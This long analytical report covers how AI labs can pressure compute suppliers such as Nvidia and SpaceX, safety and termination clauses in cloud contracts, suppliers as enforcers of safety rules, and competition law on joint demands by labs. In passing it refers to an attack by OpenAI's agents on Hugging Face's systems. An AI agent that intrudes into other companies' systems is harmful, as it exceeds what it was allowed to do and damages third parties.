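Approval did not bring Nvidia large H200 sales in China. Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked shipments and told companies to buy the chips only when necessary (Thubron, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like...*). Chinese orders had started to appear by the time two US senators demanded a halt to exports over an American smuggling case (Tom's Hardware, *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). By August 2026 Nvidia described its sales to Chinese data centres as near zero, and by its November earnings call it had stopped selling the H200 there. It still earned $2.4 billion in the October quarter from less advanced chips sold to the region.

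The Chinese government may have done more than Anthropic to limit these sales. Nvidia hardly needed them, since its total revenue rose by $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters.

Anthropic's criticism doesn't seem to have reduced its supply of Nvidia chips, which grew during the dispute. Anthropic signed its agreements with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda after Amodei's remarks at Davos, and Nvidia bought shares when Anthropic listed. Nvidia owns part of Lambda and could have made that deal difficult.

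#### A change in law

Curi (2026) reports in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic supports all three bills in the defence act and that in September 2026 it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had asked Congress to remove the bills. The association's members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

These are requests for a change in law. Anthropic may also have asked Nvidia privately to restrict its sales, but its large contracts for Nvidia capacity are with cloud providers, which do not decide where else Nvidia sells. The investment agreement gave Anthropic a more direct chance to ask, but the companies announced only money and joint engineering work.

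Both the law and Nvidia have moved towards Anthropic's position. At the end of November, Nvidia signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on exports to US adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift. Four months earlier, the company had warned that proposed limits on chip shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business".

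### What one lab could offer

Whether one lab's business could outweigh the Chinese market depends on how much each brings Nvidia in a year. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Its contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda came to as much as $117 billion in the draft prospectus that thezvi quotes and about $131 billion in later filings. Spread over seven years, that would be roughly $17 billion to $19 billion a year. These sums are rent, which also pays for buildings, electricity and the cloud's profit. The table is based on the assumption that half of the rent pays for Nvidia's equipment.

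| Source of revenue | Nvidia's revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Nvidia capacity, including SpaceX | about $27–28 billion |
| Anthropic's Nvidia capacity, without SpaceX | about $8–9 billion |
| China, at the October quarter's rate | about $10 billion |
| China, if it made up a tenth of all Nvidia's sales | about $46 billion |

One row leaves out SpaceX because SpaceX had already bought many of the chips it rents to Anthropic, so Nvidia would not lose those sales if Anthropic left. The $10 billion may include chips for purposes other than AI. Even so, one large lab and the current Chinese market are similar in size, so Anthropic is not too small a customer to make such a demand.

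Anthropic's threat to leave would still be weak. Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else, while Anthropic would have to replace a large part of its compute during a shortage and would still owe rent under its long contracts. Nvidia also cares about future sales in China, which could be several times their current level.

Anthropic could instead offer to pay Nvidia for the restriction. At a gross margin of about 75 per cent, Nvidia makes about $7.5 billion in gross profit on sales of $10 billion, equivalent to 11 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If Nvidia could use nine-tenths of the same memory and factory capacity to serve other customers at the same margin, it would lose only about $0.75 billion. The restriction is therefore cheapest in a shortage, when a lab's threat to leave is also least convincing.

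Even at that price, a lab has little reason to buy the restriction alone. If the restriction were worth $0.3 billion a year to each of four American labs, together they would gain $1.2 billion, more than it costs Nvidia, but each would rather let another lab pay. Sharing the cost would require a joint demand, which would raise competition problems. OpenAI and Google also belong to an association that opposes the bills.

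A lab that cares about the public might pay by itself if the public benefit is large. If its private benefit is $0.3 billion and it is willing to give up 20 cents of profit for each dollar of public benefit, it would pay the $0.75 billion as long as the public gained more than $2.25 billion a year. Whether the public gains that much, or gains at all, depends on how dangerous Chinese access to chips is, and people disagree about that.

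A private agreement with Nvidia would also leave AMD free to supply the same Chinese customers. If AMD replaced half of the chips Nvidia withheld, the lab would get half the benefit, while Nvidia would lose as many sales as if AMD had replaced none, and AMD would grow. An export rule binds both companies, and the lab does not have to compensate either.

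## Safety conditions that suppliers place on labs

Export rules restrict a lab's competitors. The lab's own suppliers can restrict the lab, through the contract under which it rents compute.

An acceptable-use rule lists what the lab must not do with the machines. A security requirement makes the lab protect its accounts and may also make it report break-ins. A suspension right lets the supplier cut off service while a problem lasts, and a termination right lets it end the contract. A cloud provider can act on any of these terms without going to court first, so a lab that is cut off has to argue for its capacity back while its own customers wait.

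### What two large clouds publish

Amazon and Google both publish standard terms for their clouds. The table compares the versions in force in 2025.

| | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | crime and fraud, promoting violence or terrorism, child abuse, attacks on other systems, spam | crime and fraud, violating others' rights, malware, attacks on other systems, spam |
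| Who decides | Amazon | Google |
| How fast service can stop | immediately, on notice | after 24 hours if the customer has not corrected a breach of the use policy; immediately in some cases, such as a threat to other customers |
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Appeal | no outside body except a court | no outside body except a court |

Amazon has broader discretion to suspend customers, including any whose activity might expose Amazon or anyone else to liability. A suspended customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension. Google commits to lifting an immediate suspension once the problem is resolved, and to explaining its reasons on request unless the law forbids it.

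A lab that spends billions negotiates its own agreement, which may change any of this. Anthropic's largest cloud contracts, for instance, are mostly non-cancellable, and it is not public whether a breach of the acceptable-use rules would be serious enough to end them.

Neither provider's general rules specify how a developer must test its models, but both cover some of the harm a dangerous model could cause. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would break both providers' rules if it ran on their servers. But training a model able to design a pathogen would probably not break either provider's rules if the lab kept the model private.

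### What SpaceX has reserved

In May 2026, just after SpaceX agreed to rent its first Memphis data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk posted a much broader condition on X. SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and observes that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

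*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. SpaceX's blog post did mention Anthropic's interest in data centres in orbit, according to *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (Axios, 2026).

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had to describe the deal to investors. It gave the monthly fee and stated that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage, as reproduced by Willison (2026), does not mention harm. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement itself. Companies can keep an ordinary business contract private unless they depend on it substantially. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out that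 this contract was worth about $15 billion a year to SpaceX, which had $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025. It also says that SpaceX's case for not filing the agreements rested on the 90-day exit.

No filed contract is known to contain Musk's condition, though it could be in the private text. Like a right to suspend payments for safety, however, it would probably be material to investors, so Anthropic would have had to disclose it. The company's draft prospectus warned in general terms that compute from third parties might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", CNA reports. Musk may have been overstating an ordinary acceptable-use clause or the notice period.

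### Ending a contract without alleging harm

SpaceX hardly needs a harm clause if it can end the contract by giving notice. Suppose a lab earns 4 units a month from a supplier's capacity after paying the rent, and would need 12 months to replace that capacity. With three months' notice, the lab goes without it for nine months and loses 36 units. If the supplier threatens to give notice unless the lab withdraws a model, the lab is better off complying when withdrawal costs less than 36 units.

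The supplier has to be willing to carry out the threat. If the next tenant would pay 1 a month less, sending notice costs the supplier 9 over those nine months. The lab should therefore believe the threat only if the supplier cares at least that much about the model. In a severe shortage, the next tenant may pay the same rent, so carrying out the threat would cost the supplier almost nothing.

To use a harm clause, the supplier must claim that something harmful has happened, which the lab can dispute, but it can use a notice right without making any claim. Musk had already given an innocent reason for using the notice right, that SpaceX might need the compute itself, though he also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Securities rules would require SpaceX to announce the end of such a large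 contract within four business days, but investors would not necessarily learn why it ended.

The notice right is slower than the power Musk described, and SpaceX cannot use it yet. When the companies enlarged the deal, they moved the first possible notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. Until then, SpaceX would need a breach or some other special clause to take the capacity back, so a real harm clause would matter most during this period.

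After January, Anthropic's exposure depends on how soon it can replace the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors reports that AMD is to deliver a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and that about 401 megawatts leased from the data-centre company TeraWulf should follow from late that year. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. If the replacements arrive on time, SpaceX's leverage should shrink during 2027.

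### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a condition about advanced AI into their agreement and have since rewritten it twice. Microsoft became OpenAI's investor and main cloud provider in 2019. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, so the lab could trigger a condition that limited its supplier's rights.

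In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that their announcement did not define. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

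Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

These terms mostly cover ownership and earnings, so they are only a partial precedent for a safety condition. But they show two well-advised companies becoming uncomfortable with a vague trigger that one of them controlled. The companies first brought in an outside judge, and then agreed that their largest regular payment would not depend on the judge's decision. A clause about harm to humanity is vaguer than one about AGI, and a supplier that could invoke it alone would have at least as much power as OpenAI's board once had.

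### The case for suppliers as enforcers

Many people who work on AI governance would like suppliers to enforce safety rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument most fully. Few companies can rent out enough chips to train a frontier model, so a regulator can reach many developers through them, much as it reaches criminals' money through banks.

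Heim and colleagues write that a compute provider can secure the models and machines in its care, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers claim about their work, and act against those who break the rules. The provider already collects much of the information this requires for billing. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, the provider can estimate the size of the largest training run the customer could do by multiplying the chip-hours by each chip's speed and a plausible rate of use. It does not have to read the customer's code or data.

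The provider can also act while a model is still in training, whereas a court or regulator usually acts later. Moore made a similar point in commercial terms about SpaceX, saying that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now".

Under this proposal, governments would write the rules and providers would help apply them. Most of the objections apply more strongly to a supplier that writes its own rule, interprets it and carries out the penalty.

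### Why a supplier may enforce badly

A supplier can estimate the size of a training run far more easily than it can tell whether the resulting model is dangerous. Of two runs that use the same chips for the same time, one can produce a chess program and the other a model that writes computer viruses. Confidential computing adds to the difficulty, because stronger protection of a lab's weights from its supplier also reduces what the supplier can police.

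Attestation could ease this conflict when a lab serves a finished model. An outside evaluator could test the model and sign a fingerprint of its weights, and the chip could then report whether the loaded model's fingerprint matched. The supplier would learn that the model had passed without seeing the weights. This would not work during training, because every training step changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint.

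Revenue gives suppliers a reason to ignore breaches of their safety conditions. Once a data centre is built, most of the rent is profit. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that he expected SpaceX to receive $3 billion to $4 billion a year from Anthropic, of which more than $2.5 billion would be cash profit. His revenue estimate was far too low, but he expected high margins because the main running costs are electricity and a few staff, and that is still true. A supplier that depends on one lab for a third of its revenue will hesitate to suspend it. A lab with several suppliers can also move some work elsewhere, so a strict supplier may lose the business without stopping the conduct it objects to.

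A lab cannot easily tell how to comply with a vague standard. In February 2026 Musk accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called it "misanthropic and evil". Had he applied the harm condition then, he might have thought Anthropic had already triggered it. Hajdari reports in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms for military work that month, while Musk signed a defence contract on terms Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic will not remove Claude's safeguards for use in autonomous weapons, and people could disagree about whether that refusal protects humanity or endangers the country's defence.

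SpaceX also sells Grok, a competitor to Claude. Hajdari reports that early in 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors. Grok might therefore fail a test of harm to humanity before Claude did, and there is no sign that SpaceX would cut off its own compute. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, who was less worried about the provision than about "who's running the provision", gave the Anthropic deal an 80 per cent chance of surviving two years.

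Charging the lab during a suspension eases the revenue problem but worsens the rivalry problem. Suppose a lab pays 10 a month, and a month's suspension would add 3 to the supplier's profit from its own models. If the fee stops during a suspension, the supplier loses a net 7, so it may tolerate real violations. If the fee continues, as it can under Amazon's standard terms, the supplier gains 3 and may invent violations.

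### Terms that both sides could believe

A credible clause would name events that a third party can check. For example, the lab might agree to report within 72 hours any intrusion by its agents into another company's systems, or not to serve a model that a named evaluator has found able to give serious help with a biological weapon. A lab can estimate the cost of such rules and train its staff to follow them. But a list of events leaves out dangers nobody foresaw, so the parties would need to revise it as models improve.

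Someone other than the supplier should decide whether the event has occurred. The parties could appoint a small panel in advance and require a provisional ruling within a few days. They could also make the supplier refund the fee if the panel finds the suspension unjustified. In the example above, a supplier that makes a false accusation would gain 3 but risk refunding 10, so it would profit only if the panel upheld fewer than 30 per cent of the lab's complaints. A much larger penalty would also discourage honest suppliers, because one that is 60 per cent sure of a violation already faces an expected refund of 4 if it suspends the lab.

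The length of the wind-down involves a similar choice. In the earlier example, the lab loses 48 if the supplier withdraws the capacity without notice, 36 with three months' notice, and nothing with a year's notice. A year's notice would protect the lab's customers but would be useless against a model that is attacking other companies' computers today. The clause could let the supplier stop the dangerous model at once but require it to keep the rest of the lab's capacity running for several months. The supplier would need to be able to tell the jobs apart, so the lab would probably have to label them and let the panel check the labels.

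All of this would achieve little while the supplier could still leave without giving a reason, because a supplier that expected to lose before the panel could send 90 days' notice instead. A lab would therefore want the harm clause to replace the notice right, at least for several years, and would probably have to pay for that. The supplier would gain a stronger right to stop the lab over a stated danger, but would give up some of its power to stop it for other reasons.

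## Joint demands by labs and competition law

A lab that will not buy a safety feature alone might share the cost with other labs. Suppose a feature costs a chip designer 10 to develop and nothing to add to each chip. Four labs each value it at 4. A lab that paid for it alone would lose 6, so none does. Together they value it at 16, which is 6 more than it costs.

Labs that negotiate separately miss this gain, as in the earlier example of a security feature with a one-off cost. With equal bargaining weights, each lab would pay only 2, half of what the feature is worth to it. The designer would collect 8 and lose 2, so it would not go ahead.

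### Why a joint deal can still fail

Once the feature is in every chip, every lab gets it, including those that haven't paid. The table assumes that the designer charges only its cost and that the labs that pay split that cost equally.

| Labs that pay | Payment by each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | none left out |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4 |

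Two labs would lose money if they made the deal alone, so it needs at least three. If all four labs are willing to pay, each would do better by dropping out and letting the other three pay. If only three are willing, any one of them would end the deal by dropping out.

Suppose the labs decide independently whether to pledge money, and get it back if fewer than three pledge. A lab's pledge rescues the deal when exactly two others pledge, and the lab then gains 0.67. If all three others pledge, its own pledge is unnecessary and costs it 2.5. When each lab pledges with probability p, these two effects balance if

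3p²(1 − p) × 0.67 = p³ × 2.5, which gives p ≈ 0.44

At that probability, at least three labs pledge only about 23 per cent of the time, although all four would gain from a deal that split the cost equally.

The labs could agree to pay only if all four sign. Each would then gain 1.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if one refused, the other three could still gain 2 in total by going ahead without it, so the condition is not very credible.

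The designer can prevent free-riding if it can switch the feature on only for labs that pay. This works for attestation, which protects the lab that uses it, but not for a location check meant to stop smuggling, since all the labs benefit if smuggling falls. The designer could instead put the feature in its next chips and raise every lab's bill by 2.5, which a lab could avoid only by giving up the chips. The labs would not need to agree among themselves, but the designer must know that they value the feature at more than 10 in total.

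A lab may also refuse because the feature would slow it down relative to its rivals. Suppose the feature is optional and slows training, and the value of 4 already accounts for a slowdown shared by all the labs. If one lab leaves the feature off, it trains faster and takes customers worth 1.5 from each of the others. The feature is then worth 2.5 to each of the three remaining labs, or 7.5 in total, so they will not pay 10 for it. They could pay the fourth lab to accept the slowdown, but a competition authority would see this as paying a rival to compete less.

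### What American law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, whatever their effects. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", judging whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. A company that wins a private lawsuit can recover three times its loss. A lab that decides alone what to demand from its supplier has made no agreement with its rivals, so it runs much less risk.

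Buyers can form an illegal cartel just as sellers can. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against California sugar refiners that had agreed on how much to pay farmers for sugar beets. But courts often allow open buying groups because they can cut costs. For years, federal agencies said they would not normally challenge joint purchasing in health care if the group accounted for less than 35 per cent of the product's sales and the purchases came to less than 20 per cent of each competing member's revenue.

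The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, but its limits are still a useful guide. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 60 per cent of its revenue. Labs that bought all their compute together would far exceed the old limits, though they might stay within them if they jointly bought only a security feature.

A group boycott is an agreement not to deal with someone. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that utilities refused to supply gas for its burners because a trade association had not given them a seal of approval. The association said it tested for safety, but the company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. A court might be more lenient towards a group without market power, but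 that would not help the largest labs much.

Labs would reply that their purpose is safety. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that defence difficult. The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It held that defendants could only argue that their rule helped competition.

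Labs could argue that a common security test makes chips easier to compare and encourages customers to buy them, but they could not successfully argue that they should compete less because competition makes them reckless.

Experts disagree about how far competition law lets labs coordinate on safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from balancing competitive harm against safety at all. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. His argument is more convincing for a shared test than for an agreement to develop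 models more slowly.

Competition law treats standard-setting more favourably, provided the process is fair. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that many American states adopted as law. A company proposed that the code approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, who said plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable, because a private association whose members have a commercial interest in the result does not have a legislature's immunity. But it recognised that standards can benefit competition when they are based on expert judgement and the process prevents biased members from controlling the result.

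### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Companies can defend such an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the European Commission does not have to prove a formal agreement. An exchange of information or a concerted practice can be enough.

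The European Commission's 2023 guidelines distinguish open joint purchasing from a buyer cartel, in which companies secretly coordinate what each will offer while appearing to negotiate separately. Joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the group's share is at most 15 per cent in both the market where it buys and the market where it sells. The leading labs would probably exceed that limit in the market for frontier models. Exceeding it would not make their agreement illegal, but they would need to assess the agreement's effects.

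Under the same guidelines, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The standard must also leave companies free to do better. According to Clubic, the Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaning up exhaust gases and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. Labs would repeat the carmakers' mistake if they agreed not to demand more security than their specification required.

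### Three ways to make the demand

The labs could draft a technical specification for an open standards body to publish. It might cover what a chip's signed report must contain and how an outsider can check it. Any designer could use the specification without paying a royalty, and each lab would decide alone whether to buy compliant chips and at what price. This is the safest of the designs considered here under competition law because it keeps the labs' commercial decisions separate. The labs would still have to keep prices, order volumes and release dates out of the meetings.

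Suppliers would need similar rules if they attended, because a discussion of what a new feature costs could easily turn into one about what to charge for it. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Hynix $185 million for fixing memory prices between 1998 and 2002. Both companies now make high-bandwidth memory.

A specification does not require anyone to pay the designer's cost of 10. It may still be enough if the designer would develop the feature once it knew how many customers wanted it. Otherwise, the labs could set up a joint research project and contribute 2.5 each. Under a federal law on cooperative research, courts judge such projects by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government in time are generally liable only for actual damages instead of triple. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*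 describes this protection as partial.

The labs could go further and jointly refuse to buy from any supplier that does not comply. This would put more pressure on the supplier, but it closely resembles the refusal in *Radiant Burners*. A chip designer that lost $2 billion in profit could sue for $6 billion. European guidelines are somewhat more tolerant of a buying group that threatens to suspend orders during open negotiations, but a lasting boycott is much riskier. A boycott might also fail during a shortage, because the supplier could sell to someone else.

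An agreement to limit compute purchases carries the greatest legal risk. In the earlier example of two labs selling the same service, compute cost 40 per unit, customers paid 60, and each lab sold 20 units and earned 400. If the labs agree to buy only enough compute for 15 units each, customers pay 70, as they would if the labs merged, and each lab earns 450.

Even if the labs made this agreement purely for safety, a judge would see the same higher price and profit as if safety were an excuse. Under the reasoning in the engineers' case, their motive would probably not save the agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks labs have made their position worse by talking about slowing down. He says they could instead have described a joint effort to write safety protocols, which would have led to later releases.

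### Smaller labs and suppliers

Even an open specification can exclude competitors. Suppose it costs $500 million to develop a compliant chip. A designer that sells two million chips can recover the cost by charging $250 more per chip. A new company that sells 100,000 chips would have to charge $5,000 more. The large labs might not object, since they already buy from the bigger designer, but they would lose a potential supplier and some of their bargaining power.

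The wording could also favour one established supplier over another. A specification modelled on Nvidia's confidential computing could exclude Google's TPUs, so Anthropic, which uses them, would probably resist it. More designers could meet a specification that set out what a chip must prove but not how.

Small labs also worry that they would pay for features chosen by their larger rivals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on similar grounds to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gomez has a stake because Cohere competes with the companies he criticised. But an open vote does not fully answer his objection if only the largest labs can spare engineers to attend every meeting.

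### The calls for coordination in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the same theme. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of competition law to cover some safety conversations. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the waiver would let labs discuss joint limits on pace, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

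OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they did not need a waiver for these talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. His position is compatible with Amodei's because the talks appear to have been about safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow down.

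On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these layers as model monitoring, internal teams to check the monitoring, outside auditors, and an independent board committee.

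Neither these four layers nor Amodei's three steps, as reported, set terms for the supply of compute. The accord's omission is striking because Nvidia was there and could have been asked. The regular meetings could still give labs a place to raise a chip specification with their most important supplier. The president's approval of the meetings would not by itself give the labs immunity from competition law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol, the Supreme Court said that informal approval by officials gave no immunity.

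#### Guidance and exemptions since then

Competition officials were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that his department was considering an update to its cybersecurity guidance and that he offered to meet any lab with a concern, though none had yet asked for a meeting.

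Under the 2014 cybersecurity guidance, companies can usually share technical information about threats. According to Mondaq, the guidance is a good model for exchanging reports of incidents or weaknesses in AI systems, but not for discussing capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. A chip specification falls somewhere in between because it is technical but also affects which products labs buy.

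*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not passed that bill by early December. An exemption for sharing information would not cover a joint demand for better chips or a joint refusal to buy.

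The Justice Department's AI guidance of 3 December concerns how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the document creates no new legal obligations, and Smalley mentions no protection for agreements between competitors. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on such agreements in December 2024. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* announced work on a replacement in February 2026, and there is no sign that the agencies have finished it.

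Labs that want to draw up a chip specification can, without waiting for an exemption, describe the plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed an exemption, and several thought letters or other guidance would help. Courts can find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq, but a favourable letter would not stop a state or an excluded supplier from suing, so labs would still need an open process.

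### A legal requirement instead

Labs face much less legal risk if they jointly ask Congress to require a chip feature than if they jointly impose the requirement themselves, because American competition law generally protects genuine lobbying, even by companies hoping to harm a competitor. If Congress required the feature in the four-lab example, every designer would have to provide it and no lab could leave it off to gain speed. The designer could recover its cost of 10 from all its customers. A requirement would also bind suppliers that had no part in the labs' agreement, though foreign labs using foreign chips might escape it.

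A mistake would be harder to correct under a law than under a voluntary deal. Suppose the feature costs 10 and each of the four labs actually values it at 2, for a total of 8. A voluntary deal would fail, as it should if nobody else benefits. A law would impose the feature anyway and waste 2, unless the feature was worth at least that much to the public. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a related problem, using a model of companies that adapt a supplier's AI model. In that model, subsidies for compute help consumers only when compute and data preparation are cheap, while measures to increase price competition help only when they are expensive. As compute gets cheaper, a measure that once worked may stop working. The paper does not cover security rules, but a rule about chip hardware could become outdated for similar reasons.

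Large companies can also influence the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes the journalist Rebecca Kern, who says that OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape AI legislation in New York and Illinois. She thinks a federal law based on that legislation would meet less resistance from the industry. That might be because the rules are practical, or because they suit the companies that helped shape them. A company outside the process can at least read a public bill and complain to legislators, but it may not learn about a private agreement until a supplier turns it away.

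Most of the AI bills would not do what the four labs in the example want. The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The chip security bills come closer, but their purpose is to control exports.

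A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal would change the compute market far more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, ban exclusive bundling deals, and stop AI companies from holding shares in each other. Google could no longer both make TPUs and train Gemini, and Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic. This would remove some conflicts of interest between labs and their suppliers, but also a source of funding for the labs. The proposal is only an outline and does not define an AI company.

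Legislators could also leave the technical details to a standards body and require chips to meet its specification. Many American states did this with the electrical code at issue in *Allied Tube*, which is why the steel makers recruited 230 voters. Chip designers would have at least as strong a reason to try to control a specification that every AI chip had to meet.

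## Comparison with other markets of few sellers and few buyers

In some other concentrated markets, most clearly the market for aircraft engines, the law already requires suppliers to meet safety conditions regardless of what their customers ask for.

### Aircraft engines

No airliner engine can enter service until a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, has certified its design. The maker has to demonstrate, for example, that the engine's casing will contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. Aircraft makers therefore don't have to pay extra for this protection, and they can't give it up for a lower price.

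Airbus and Boeing build nearly all the world's large airliners. Airlines that order an Airbus A320neo can choose an engine from Pratt & Whitney, part of RTX, or from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and Safran. Boeing's competing 737 MAX comes only with a CFM engine. GE Aerospace and Rolls-Royce make most of the engines for larger aircraft.

An aircraft maker and an engine maker usually sign a long agreement for each aircraft model and settle delivery volumes during its term. In February 2026, a Pratt & Whitney executive was confident of agreeing volumes with Airbus "like every year", according to Aviation Week (2026). The two companies then argued for months. FlightGlobal reported that Pratt & Whitney would not commit to the number of engines Airbus had ordered. Airbus lowered its production goal for the end of 2027 from 75 A320neo-family aircraft a month to between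 70 and 75, and said it had started a process to enforce its contractual rights.

Airbus aimed to deliver about 870 aircraft of all types in 2026 but said its factories could have produced more than 900, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus criticises Pratt & Whitney for supply shortages*. On those figures, the engine shortage lowered its target by at least 30 aircraft. By July Airbus was more conciliatory and thought it might deliver as many as 890, as Hepher and Loeve reported in *Airbus upbeat on deliveries after strong Q2, softens tone in engine dispute*. It still expected engine supply to limit production in 2027 and no relief before 2028, according to *Airbus will 2027 keine A320neo-"Glider" bauen* (2026).

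Airbus did not get its engines on time from Pratt & Whitney, even though it has a contract and is one of only two large customers for airliner engines. Airlines were also waiting for engines and parts for aircraft already in service. The chief executive of RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, said it was balancing the two groups and had raised engine deliveries by 50 per cent the year before, according to Mexico Business News' *Airbus Cuts A320neo Output, Pressures Pratt & Whitney*.

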